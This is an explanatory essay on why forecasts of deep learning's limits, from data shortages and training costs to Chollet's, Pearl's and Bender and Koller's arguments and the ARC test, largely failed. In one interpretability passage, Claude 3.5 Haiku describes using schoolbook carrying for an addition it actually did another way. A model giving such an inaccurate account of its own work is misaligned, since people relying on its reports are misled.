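Judging the report may be harder than writing it. A judge with twenty minutes can see that it is clear and well organised, but will probably miss that it gets one of its forty sources wrong or leaves out the town most like this one. As reports get longer and their topics more complicated, people's choices depend more on whether a report looks thoughtful and less on its substance. Developers can add automatic checks that each source exists and supports the sentence that cites it. These checks can't determine whether the council should have asked about buses at all, when the real problem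 might be that the clinic had moved out of town.

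## Why did shortages of data and computing power not stop progress?

When a network learns from examples, people don't have to write down the rules, but someone has to supply the examples. For example, no council has ten thousand bus reports on file labelled with the right conclusions. In the 2010s, practitioners who knew that networks could learn things nobody can explain still expected a shortage of examples. Some also expected the computers to become too expensive.

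Critics who objected that data and computing power were scarce were partly conceding that the method could work with enough of both. Even Marcus (2018), who complained that nobody has infinite data, allowed in *Deep Learning* that with infinite data and computing resources "there might be little need for any other technique".

### The need for labelled examples

In the article that gave executives his one-second rule, Andrew Ng also warned them that the need for large amounts of data was the "Achilles' heel" of the AI of the day. A program that finds people in photographs needed tens to hundreds of thousands of pictures, each labeled to show whether anyone was in it. Speech recognition needed tens of thousands of hours of audio with transcripts. If typing up an hour of speech takes four hours, 10,000 hours would keep one typist busy for about twenty years.

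Ng concluded from this that a leading AI team could copy another team's software within a year or two, but would find it extremely hard to get that team's data.

Marcus put the need for large amounts of data first in his list of ten limits of deep learning. He invented the word *schmister*, meaning a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears that definition can immediately tell whether they have a schmister and work out that their parents probably no longer do. He wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples. He added that seven-month-old babies in his own experiments had learned abstract, language-like rules in two minutes.

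Geoffrey Hinton, whose research had done much to start the deep learning boom, shared the critics' worry. In 2017, he and his co-authors warned that the usual image networks might need exponentially more labelled pictures to recognise objects from new angles, a warning that Marcus quoted.

François Chollet's example, on the Keras Blog, was a rocket. To learn the launch settings that would land it on the moon, he wrote, a deep network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches, while people can work out the physics and succeed in one or a few. (That flatters people slightly. The Soviet Union made the first soft landing on the moon in 1966, after about eleven failures.)

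All three correctly described the standard method of the time. For each new task, a team collected a labelled dataset and usually trained a network on it from scratch, so the network had to learn even basics, such as what an edge or a noun was, from that dataset.

### Where the examples came from instead

Pretraining was the first big change. A network that has already learned English by predicting words needs labelled examples only to learn which distinction matters for the task. In 2018, the year of Marcus's paper, Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder pretrained a network on Wikipedia and then trained it to classify texts, such as film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. With 100 labelled examples, it did as well as a network trained from scratch on up to 100 times as many.

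The same approach soon worked for both of Ng's examples. In 2020 Facebook researchers built wav2vec 2.0, which learned from 53,000 hours of recordings without transcripts. They hid stretches of the sound and trained the network to pick out what belonged in each gap. After that, it needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to reach an error rate of 4.8% on clearly read audiobooks. Ng had been about right on the hours of audio needed, but hardly any of it had to be transcribed.

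OpenAI's CLIP (2021) learned from 400 million pictures and the captions people had put beside them on the web. It used none of ImageNet's labels, yet it classified ImageNet's photographs as accurately as a standard 2015 network trained on all 1.28 million labelled ones.

The second change was that a separate training set for each task became optional. In 2020, OpenAI showed with GPT-3 that a user could put a few solved examples in the prompt, followed by a new case, and the model would often solve the new case correctly. This is called *in-context learning*, and it doesn't change the model's weights. The model is still predicting the next token. If the prompt lists English words with their French equivalents and ends with one more English word, the most likely continuation is that word's French equivalent. Web pages are full of quizzes, glossaries and tables in which later entries follow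 the pattern of earlier ones, so a model has to learn to pick up patterns within a text to predict web pages well.

OpenAI typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples of a task. On a test that asks for the last word of a passage, GPT-3 got 76% right with no examples, 73% with one, and 86% with several. The examples helped partly by showing the model that the answer should be exactly one word, which is less than teaching it a new skill.

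But OpenAI also tried a test very close to Marcus's schmister example. After one worked example with a different made-up word, it told GPT-3 that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and started doing crazy farduddles. Using a new word in a sentence is easier than deciding who counts as a schmister, but current models also do that without trouble. Marcus had written "currently", so he was not making a forecast, but his statement was out of date in less than two and a half years.

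Reinforcement learning then supplied examples that no person had written. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model, R1-Zero, that practised on problems whose answers a program could check. For mathematics, the researchers supplied final answers but no worked solutions, and rewarded the model when its answer matched. Its score on a mathematics competition for American school pupils rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek then had a related model write solutions, threw away the bad ones, and trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them made this way.

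A simulator can do the same job for the rocket because a million simulated launches cost very little, but somebody has to know enough physics to build it. A language model can also approach the problem as a human would, using physics learned from textbooks to write a program that calculates the trajectory.

Training on generated data can make models worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when each model learned only from the previous model's output, the rarer kinds of text disappeared first and later models produced nonsense. Other researchers found that keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevented the damage. Filtering the generated data also helps, and is easiest where a program can recognise a wrong answer.

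Generated data also weakened the barrier that Ng thought would protect businesses. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, cite a disclosure by Anthropic that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. A competitor without access to Anthropic's training data can still ask Claude many questions and train on the answers. Hospital records and factory logs are still hard to get because no public model will output them.

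### What more text and a bigger model buy

Pretraining replaced the shortage of labels with an enormous appetite for plain text and computing power. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured that appetite by training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

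*L* is the loss, the average penalty per token (the negative logarithm described earlier) when the model predicts text it hasn't seen. *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite text. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that set how large those two terms are and how fast they shrink. The team estimated *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

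DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens of training. Putting those numbers in gives

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(2.8 \times 10^{11})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(3 \times 10^{11})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 \approx 1.99$$

The text term is nearly five times the size term, so Gopher was too big for the amount it had read. The computing power that training takes is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, which means a developer can swap one for the other. Hoffmann's team built Chinchilla, with a quarter of the weights and more than four times the text, for about the same computing power:

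| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Extra loss from finite size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Extra loss from finite text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

The difference looks trivial, but on a large set of exam questions in 57 subjects Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60%.

Marcus was right that deep learning needs a lot of data. With these constants, each halving of the text term takes about twelve times as much text. But developers could also use the formula to estimate roughly how well a model would perform before they paid to train it. The formula predicts only how well a model guesses text, not the loss at which it will become able to debug a program. The constants are also uncertain. In 2024 another team reanalysed DeepMind's data and got noticeably different values, so the shape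 of the curve is more trustworthy than the exact constants.

### Pesenti and the price of an experiment

If each improvement takes several times more computing power than the last, further improvements eventually become unaffordable. Jérôme Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, thought in 2019 that this point was close. "I can tell you this is keeping me up at night," he told a conference in July, as VentureBeat (2019) reported. He said companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most they could afford for a single experiment. He cited an OpenAI analysis which found that the computing power behind the leading systems had grown tenfold every year since 2012. He thought more computing power would still bring gains, but that its growth would have to slow because nobody could keep up with that pace.

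In December he told *Wired* more bluntly that the field was going to "hit the wall". He said the top experiments might cost seven figures, but would not reach nine or ten because nobody could afford it. Mic's *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down* and others repeated the "hit the wall" remark.

He was right that the pace could not last. An experiment that cost a million dollars in 2019 would have cost ten trillion dollars by 2026 if its cost had risen tenfold every year. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research institute Epoch AI, found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, the same experiment would cost about $460 million in 2026.

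Training costs reached the nine figures he had called impossible. OpenAI's chief executive said that training GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million, a figure repeated by Fortune (2024). Epoch AI estimated the cost of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at $490 million. Facebook, now called Meta, used about 31 million hours of computing time on top-end chips to train one model in 2024, which would cost about $60 million at $2 an hour.

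People who expected training costs to explode were also wrong. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2023 that there might be a $10 billion model by 2025. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, reports that the most expensive known training run cost only about ten times as much as GPT-4's.

However, the final training run is a small part of the cost of developing models. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for trial runs, generated data, basic research and models it did not release.

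Pesenti misjudged what companies would be willing to pay. Facebook made a profit of about $18 billion in 2019, so it could have afforded a $100 million experiment with about half a percent of that. It had no good reason to, because nobody was earning much from large language models. By 2026 Anthropic was earning billions from them. It spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter, against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to its stock-market prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts third-quarter spending at nearly $10 billion, up from $433 million in all of 2023. These sums include running the models for customers, so they aren't directly comparable with the cost of an experiment, but revenue from those customers makes the experiments affordable.

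He also deserves credit for saying that better hardware and software might matter more than brute force. VentureBeat added the example of Pluribus, a poker program that took only $150 of cloud computing to train, according to its researchers. Efficiency improved a great deal, but developers mostly used the savings to train bigger models. Fortune reported that the computing power behind the most capable models was growing about fourfold a year while the cost only tripled.

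Progress may still hit a wall later. Anthropic has committed to spending between $542 billion and $567 billion on computing, many times its current annual revenue. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* noted in June 2026 that investment spending by five of the largest technology companies was on course to exceed the cash their businesses bring in. But Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, thought finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Pesenti also said "at some point", and that part of his claim can't be proved wrong because it sets no deadline.

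### Fortner and the death of speech recognition

In 2010, nine years before Pesenti's remark, the blogger Robert Fortner wrote in *Rest in Peas* that speech recognition had stopped improving. He reported that accuracy on ordinary conversation had levelled off at about 80% in 2001, while people managed as much as 98%.

Speech recognition programs of the time estimated how likely different word sequences were. "Serve as the inspiration" is ten times as likely as the similar-sounding "serve as the installation", so a program chose "inspiration". More text made these estimates more precise, and the supply of digital text had grown from about a million words in the 1980s to a trillion-word collection from Google in 2006. Accuracy rose with the supply of text, then stopped rising. After 2001, Fortner wrote, "Adding data or computing power made no difference." Researchers at Carnegie Mellon checked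 again in 2006 and found nothing had changed. The Pentagon's research agency had moved its funding elsewhere, and the US standards institute had stopped running its yearly test.

Fortner wasn't a practitioner, but leading speech researchers supported his view. They had written the year before that nobody could predict and collect separate data for every type of speech. Fortner concluded that the sounds alone don't carry enough information, that a machine would have to understand what people were saying, and that attempts to give it that understanding had failed too.

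The industry objected to Fortner's post. Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* called it "poorly informed" and compared it to declaring aeronautical engineering dead because airliners can't take people to the moon. In June, Physics Today's *Computers make strides in recognizing speech* (2010) summarised a newspaper report that speech recognition software could now handle routine conversations at doctors' offices. These replies showed that speech recognition was useful, which Fortner's figures didn't contradict. He was mostly talking about stagnant accuracy, as Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn’t Dead* pointed out.

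The real answer came a year later from Microsoft, whose speech group, according to Fortner, no longer had any project aiming at human-level performance. Frank Seide and colleagues put a deep neural network in the part of the system that matches sounds to pieces of words. On a test of recorded phone calls, the share of wrong words fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. Both versions had learned from the same 300 or so hours of speech, so extra data did not cause the gain.

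Speech recognition errors kept falling after that. The computer scientist Lemire (2015) mentioned that Apple put Siri's error rate at 5%, though people speak to Siri in short, clear requests. Lemire still guessed that matching a competent adult would take about as much money as the field had spent in all previous decades, barring a lucky break. In October 2016 Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.9% on a standard set of phone conversations, matching the rate of the professional transcribers it had tested on the same set.

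Fortner read the graph correctly. The old method had stopped improving, and more text would probably have helped little. But he treated the plateau as evidence about the task rather than about the method that produced it. He allowed that another method might exist, but thought it would be harder than the one that had failed. One succeeded within a year, though neural networks for speech were decades old by then and had needed faster computers to become practical.

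Matching human transcribers on American phone calls was also a narrower success than it sounds. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford tested five companies' systems on interviews and found that they got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The systems had probably been trained on too little speech in the kinds of English that many Black Americans speak, so in this case they did need more data.

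### When will the text run out?

Since 2022, the plateau that practitioners have discussed most is the one expected when developers run out of human text. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that year that developers would probably use up the high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they revised the estimate, putting the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expecting developers to use it all up between 2026 and 2032. They moved the date because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be nearly as good as books and articles, and because models can benefit from training on the same text several times. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times was almost as useful as training on fresh text.

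The published training sets have grown very fast:

| Model | Year | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0.3 trillion |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 1.4 trillion |
| Meta's Llama 3 | 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 trillion |

At that pace, the total would reach 300 trillion tokens in about 2027. But Qwen3's total already includes textbooks, exercises and code written by other models, as well as text that a model extracted from PDF files, so the total can grow without reducing the stock of remaining text.

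In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a research conference that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because "we have but one internet". His claim was limited to pretraining, and he expected other methods to take over. The two years since then fit that prediction fairly well. METR's time horizons grew faster than before and AI systems began to settle famous mathematical problems, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check was an important part of this progress. The leading American companies no longer publish how much text they use, so outsiders can't tell how close they are to running out.

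DeepMind's formula suggests that running out of text would matter less than it sounds. Going from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens to the full 300 trillion would lower the formula's text term from 0.084 to 0.036. That is a smaller gain than Chinchilla got from an extra 1.1 trillion tokens, although the estimate extrapolates far beyond the models used to fit the formula.

### Where data is still short

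A thirteen-year-old has heard or read something like 100 million words. Llama 3 was trained on about 100,000 times as many. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the child has also spent thirteen years seeing and handling things, and can't write code in twenty programming languages. Still, no way of training large language models has come close to removing the difference. Marcus's observation that people learn from far less is as true as it was in 2018, but it didn't imply that machines couldn't learn the same things, because developers could give them far more text.

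That only works where there is material to learn from. It doesn't exist for Maasai, and there is much less of it for Icelandic than for English, as the translation scores showed. There is also little or no material available on skills that people seldom write about or film in useful detail, or on anything that a company keeps on its own servers.

The data shortage is worst in robotics. A robot can learn from text that wet plates are slippery, but not how hard to grip one, because web pages don't record the forces in people's fingers as they wash up. Companies have to collect this data by having people steer robots or wear sensors. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist AI said it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of handling real objects, an exceptionally large collection for the field. That is about 31 years of data, while reading Llama 3's training text day and night at 250 words a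 minute would take more than 80,000 years. Simulators have helped robots learn to walk and keep their balance, but they're less reliable for cloth, food and other things that bend or squash.

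## Why did knowing how the systems work mislead?

A forecast that depends on a shortage is never very secure, because the shortage can end. Some practitioners thought their argument was firmer because it was based on what a neural network is, which neither money nor data can change. They understood these systems unusually well, and most of what they said about the systems was true.

### Chollet's paper ball

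The clearest example is the May 2017 post on the Keras Blog in which François Chollet ruled out programming by deep learning. He compared a trained network to someone uncrumpling a ball of paper. The crumpled ball is the data, each layer makes one small movement, and the whole series of movements smooths out the sheet. His argument went roughly like this:

1. A network is a chain of simple, continuous transformations that turns one list of numbers into another.
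2. It can learn such a transformation only from a dense sampling of examples, so it copes only with cases very close to those it has seen.
3. Most programs either can't be expressed as a transformation of this kind or are too hard for a network to learn.
4. So anything that needs reasoning is out of reach for deep learning, however much data it gets.

*Continuous* means the output never jumps when the input changes very slightly. Networks are built this way because training adjusts the weights a little at a time, which works only if the error changes gradually.

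Chollet was right about this, and it is still essentially true of large language models, but it rules out less than it seems to. For example, "exclusive or" (XOR) is a logical operation that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The formula *x* + *y* − 2*xy* is smooth, yet it matches XOR exactly, giving 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1). It also gives in-between values for in-between inputs, but XOR doesn't use those inputs. Text is also made of separate symbols, so a network only has to be right at isolated points, and a smooth function can pass through any finite number of them.

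A language model in use also involves a discrete step and a loop, not just a smooth transformation. The network produces probabilities, a small program picks one token and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text.

Networks trained from scratch on one task generally did need dense sampling. But whether a sample is dense depends on which cases count as close together. After pretraining, a network can have similar internal representations for two sentences that share no words but mean the same thing. A request that looks new to a person may therefore be close to many examples in the training data.

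Most programs don't fit in a network of practical size, but a network doesn't have to be the program, as Chollet's argument assumed. It only has to write the program and let a computer run it, just as a programmer who would make mistakes sorting ten thousand names by hand can write ten lines of code that sort them perfectly. In the third edition of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python* (2025), Chollet writes that the space of useful programs may look a lot like a continuous manifold, the kind of smooth surface that networks learn well, even though each program is discrete. He concludes only that networks could guide a search for programs, but the same observation would explain why they can write code directly.

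He had softened the claim long before that. By 2019, in the *François Chollet* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said there were no hard limits on what a deep network could learn, given a flexible enough model and dense enough data. That might take 10,000 examples or "trillions and trillions". He thought a network could probably not keep up an enjoyable twenty-minute conversation, but he wouldn't rule it out. His objection was about how much data a network would need, and readily available text met much of that need.

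Chollet was firmer about driving. He said that one big network running a self-driving car from end to end "wouldn't work at all", because nobody could sample driving densely enough. By 2024 Tesla was selling driver-assistance software that it described as a single network from camera to steering. It still needed human supervision, so Chollet was right that this was a hard way to build a driverless car, but his claim that it wouldn't work at all was too strong.

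### Two sets of theorems

Chollet's argument was informal. Other researchers have proved limits on particular kinds of network, and nobody has found a mistake in their proofs. But people go wrong when they apply these results to systems the proofs don't cover.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published the most famous limits in *Perceptrons* (1969). In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is greater than a threshold *t*. Suppose one could compute XOR with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. The four cases require:

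$$0 \le t, \qquad w_1 > t, \qquad w_2 > t, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le t$$

The two middle conditions imply that *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t* ≥ *t*, which contradicts the last condition. No choice of weights works, so more training can't help.

Adding a layer solves the problem. One unit in the new layer detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are on, and the output unit subtracts the second signal from the first. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers had more power, but nobody then had a good way to train them. Their "intuitive judgment" was that extending the perceptron to many layers would be "sterile". In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for working out how much each weight in a many-layered network contributes to the error. They used it to train networks with a middle layer on XOR and other problems.

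The theorem is still correct, and the judgement that appeared beside it was wrong.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, two computer scientists, proved limits on the transformer in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. They showed that when it has to answer in one pass, and its internal numbers have limited precision, it can solve only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve. (The circuits are made of threshold gates, which, like a perceptron, check whether enough of their inputs are on.)

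Suppose someone lines up five cups and swaps pairs of them according to a long list, and a model has to output each cup's final position. If a widely held assumption in complexity theory is right, no single transformer can do this in one pass for lists of every length.

The parity of a string of bits, meaning whether the number of 1s is odd or even, is easier to work out in written steps than in one pass. In one pass, the network has to account for every bit, because flipping any bit reverses the answer. A transformer gathers information from different positions by taking weighted averages. If it weights 1,000 bits equally, flipping one of them moves the average by only 0.001, and the network has to turn that shift into the opposite answer. David Chiang and Peter Cholak built by hand a transformer that can do this, so parity is possible in one pass. But transformers trained on parity usually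 fail on strings longer than those in their training data.

Step by step, the task is easy. For the string 101101, the model writes down a running answer after each bit:

| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of 1s so far | odd | odd | even | odd | odd | even |

Each entry the model writes depends only on the previous entry and the next bit. Combining those two is XOR, which needs only one extra layer, and the written text serves as the memory. The work still grows with the length of the string, so 1,000 bits need 1,000 steps. If the model made an error on 0.1% of steps, it would complete all 1,000 correctly only about 37% of the time. A model with access to a computer can avoid this problem by writing a one-line program to count the 1s.

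Merrill and Sabharwal themselves analysed this way around the limit in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. A few intermediate steps help only slightly. But if the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, including tracking the cups. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Still, it means the limit applies to answering without intermediate steps, and users had been asking models to think step by step since 2022.

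### Pearl and curve fitting

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, said that all the impressive achievements of deep learning "amount to just curve fitting", as Quanta Magazine reported in *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018). Pearl had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, largely for his work on reasoning with probabilities and causes.

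A theorem also supported the remark. Pearl arranges questions on a "ladder of causation" with three levels. The lowest is about observation, such as which things tend to occur together. The next is about intervention, or what would happen if someone changed something. The highest is about what would have happened if things had been different. In general, data from one level isn't enough to answer questions from a higher one.

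Suppose a log shows that a red lamp and a green lamp are always on or off together. The red lamp may power the green one, the green may power the red, or one switch may control both. The log would be the same in all three cases, so however long it is, you can't tell from it whether the green lamp would go out if someone unscrewed the red bulb. Pearl told Quanta Magazine that all the machine learning he saw worked in "diagnostic mode", labelling things as cats or tigers without dealing with intervention.

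But a language model can also read the lamps' manual, which may say that the green lamp takes its power from the red one. The model is still fitting a curve, but people have already done the experiments, or built the lamps, and written down what causes what.

Pearl accepted this in September 2023, when Dana Mackenzie, who had written *The Book of Why* with him, asked whether AI programs were still stuck on the lowest level, as the book said. According to Amstat News (2023), Pearl replied that the restrictions no longer held because "text may contain information on levels two and three". His theorem about the three levels was still correct, but he had wrongly assumed that networks would only ever get data from the lowest one.

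Agents can also collect their own evidence about interventions. A coding agent does this when it changes one line of a program and runs the tests again to see the effect.

How far models can reason about causes is less clear. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, a 2023 study published by Microsoft, found that methods based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat existing algorithms on several tests. In one test, the model had to identify which of two named quantities, such as altitude and temperature, affects the other. The best method was right 97% of the time. But the language models could use the names of the quantities, while the older algorithms had only columns of numbers. The models had probably also been trained on some of the test.

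In 2023, Zhijing Jin and colleagues gave 17 models descriptions of correlations among unnamed variables and asked what followed about causes. The models did little better than guessing. That fits Pearl's explanation well, since they evidently had causal facts from text but couldn't derive new ones from correlations. But most of them answered without writing out any reasoning, so the result is a poor guide to the models of 2026.

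Wu and Yu conclude in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation* that language models have refuted Pearl's criticism of AI, but that much of his causal theory still holds. They still see value in giving AI systems a separate engine for causal inference. That seems right for a drug trial, where the answer isn't in any manual.

### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller also made a more general argument in the 2020 paper that reported GPT-2's failures on their test questions about a bear and an addition problem. They defined *form* as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and *meaning* as the relation between form and something outside language, in particular what the speaker is trying to communicate. They argued that a system that learns only from form can't learn meaning, because it never encounters the things outside language that form relates to.

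They illustrated this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at spotting statistical patterns. After listening for a long time, it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, but then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks how B got on. The octopus can't build one because it doesn't know what the words "rope" and "coconut" refer to, though it may get away with replying that the idea is great. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help, and the octopus can't give any useful advice.

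If meaning is a relation to something outside language, it is hard to see how anyone could learn all of it from language alone. That part of the argument may well be sound. But it doesn't follow that the octopus will fail to help A when the bear arrives, because advice about bears is also form, and somebody could have sent it through the cable.

The octopus heard one conversation between two people on islands, while a language model is trained on survival guides, physics textbooks and many accounts of bears. In that text, relations between words reflect relations between things. For example, sticks appear with fire, sharpening and reach, and bears appear with noise, food and backing away slowly. A system that captures enough of these relations can give good advice for a situation that nobody has described, whether or not it knows what a bear is.

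Bender and Koller also imagined a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, with no examples of what the programs do when they run. They argued that it could not learn to execute one. In 2024 Alex Gu and colleagues asked models to predict the output of short Python functions, and GPT-4 got about 81% right when it wrote out its reasoning. GPT-4 doesn't meet Bender and Koller's condition, because its training text surely included programs printed next to their results. But real text is full of such pairs, and developers were never going to remove them to match the thought experiment.

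### Understanding a task and doing it

The 2017 Keras Blog post also warned readers never to believe that networks understand the tasks they perform, "at least not in a way that would make sense to us". Axios' *AI pioneer proposes new roadmap to intelligent machines* quoted Pearl on machines with "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence", and he told XL Semanal (2022) that existing machines only simulate human thought. None of these statements rules out any particular task, so success at a task cannot refute them. They become impossibility claims only if one also assumes that the task needs understanding, as Hofstadter did for translation.

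An example in Chollet's textbook illustrates why that assumption is risky. In the 1970s the AI pioneer Allen Newell proposed chess as a goal for the field, because playing it seemed to require perception, reasoning and memory. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and researchers learned very little about human intelligence from it. Chollet's "shortcut rule" is that engineers who aim at a fixed task will find a way to do it without the abilities it was supposed to require. He uses the rule to argue that success at a task doesn't prove intelligence, but it also means that a machine without intelligence might still succeed.

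A separate question is whether networks form anything like an internal model of the world, which researchers can investigate by looking inside them. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on about 20 million games of Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. The network saw only lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to suggest moves that were almost always legal, even though the games were random and it had seen hardly any of the test positions before.

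The researchers then trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to identify what was on each square from the larger network's internal numbers. Its error rate was 1.7%, compared with 26% on an untrained network. When they changed the internal numbers to flip a disc on this hidden board, the network began suggesting moves that were legal on the altered board, which showed that it was using the board and not just storing it. Neel Nanda later found a simpler encoding inside the network, which recorded each square as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white.

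A network's hidden model can also be inaccurate. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on turn-by-turn directions from taxi journeys in New York. It gave valid directions nearly every time, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map that its answers implied, the map contained streets that don't exist and flyovers across other roads. When they closed 1% of the streets, forcing detours, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%, much as Chollet would have predicted.

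Larger models show a similar mixture. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In a single pass, the network first activates a representation of Texas and then uses it to reach Austin. When they replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is a small example of function composition, which means feeding the result of one operation into another. Chollet's textbook says that language models are "entirely incapable" of it.

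The same researchers looked at how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer, another works out the exact last digit, 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it did the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Chollet was partly right about addition, because the network hadn't learned the schoolbook procedure and part of its method was the sort of approximation he had described. But it still got the right answer, and for longer sums a model can write out the columns, as it can with parity.

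### What Chollet changed

The revised textbook chapter repeats the geometric argument almost word for word. It says that a network is a chain of continuous transformations and that most programs can't be expressed as one. It also keeps the rocket example from the 2017 post, but raises the number of launches needed from thousands to "tens of thousands or even millions".

The conclusions are weaker, however. In the new headings, deep learning models "struggle" to adapt to novelty and to learn programs that generalise, whereas reasoning was previously described as out of reach. The limitations no longer include the example of turning a product description into a codebase. Chollet now says that training a network to sort five numbers is possible but frustrating, and that it will still make occasional mistakes.

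But he doesn't present this as a retreat. He writes that the field has "not made any progress" on these problems since he began pointing them out in 2017, even though models have grown by four or five orders of magnitude. He compares a language model to a database that stores millions of small programs from its training text. A prompt fetches one of these programs, so in his view the model can't solve a problem that has no close equivalent in that text.

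Chollet's main evidence is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test he released in 2019 to measure how well a system adapts to problems it can't have practised. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no knowledge of language or facts, and each has its own rule. Chollet thinks any reader would easily score above 95%. From 2019 to 2025, language models that answered without extra reasoning grew about 50,000-fold, and their scores rose from 0% to around 10%.

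In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. It solved 76% of the puzzles at about $200 each, and 88% at more than $20,000 each. Chollet called this the first sign of genuine fluid intelligence in an AI model, though he thought it felt like "cracking a code with a supercomputer".

He explains the jump as *test-time adaptation*, in which the system searches or learns while it works on the problem. Plain deep learning does not do this. This is his best defence. If "deep learning" means a network that answers in one pass, the ARC scores suggest that he was largely right about its limits, and the theorems about transformers support this too. His claim about 2017 deep learning can stand even though the forecast people drew from it has failed, because developers added chain of thought, reinforcement learning and tools to the systems.

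Chollet had also applied his 2017 argument to reinforcement learning, which weakens this defence. In the companion post on the Keras Blog, he expected reasoning to come from models that were mostly not differentiable (a differentiable model is smooth enough to train by adjusting its weights in small steps), so backpropagation could not remain the main training method. He named genetic algorithms as one alternative. But reasoning models like o3 are still transformers, and developers still train them by adjusting their weights in small steps, with rewards for good answers. Chollet was right that something was missing, but he expected that adding it would require a much more radical change.

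### ARC since o3

Chollet and Mike Knoop had set up a nonprofit, ARC Prize, in 2024 to run competitions on the test. In March 2025 it released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, and o3 scored only in the low double digits on it at a reasonable cost. The best entry in that year's competition reached 24%, and ARC Prize wrote in announcing the results that new ideas were "still needed."

ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It replaces the grids with small video games without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

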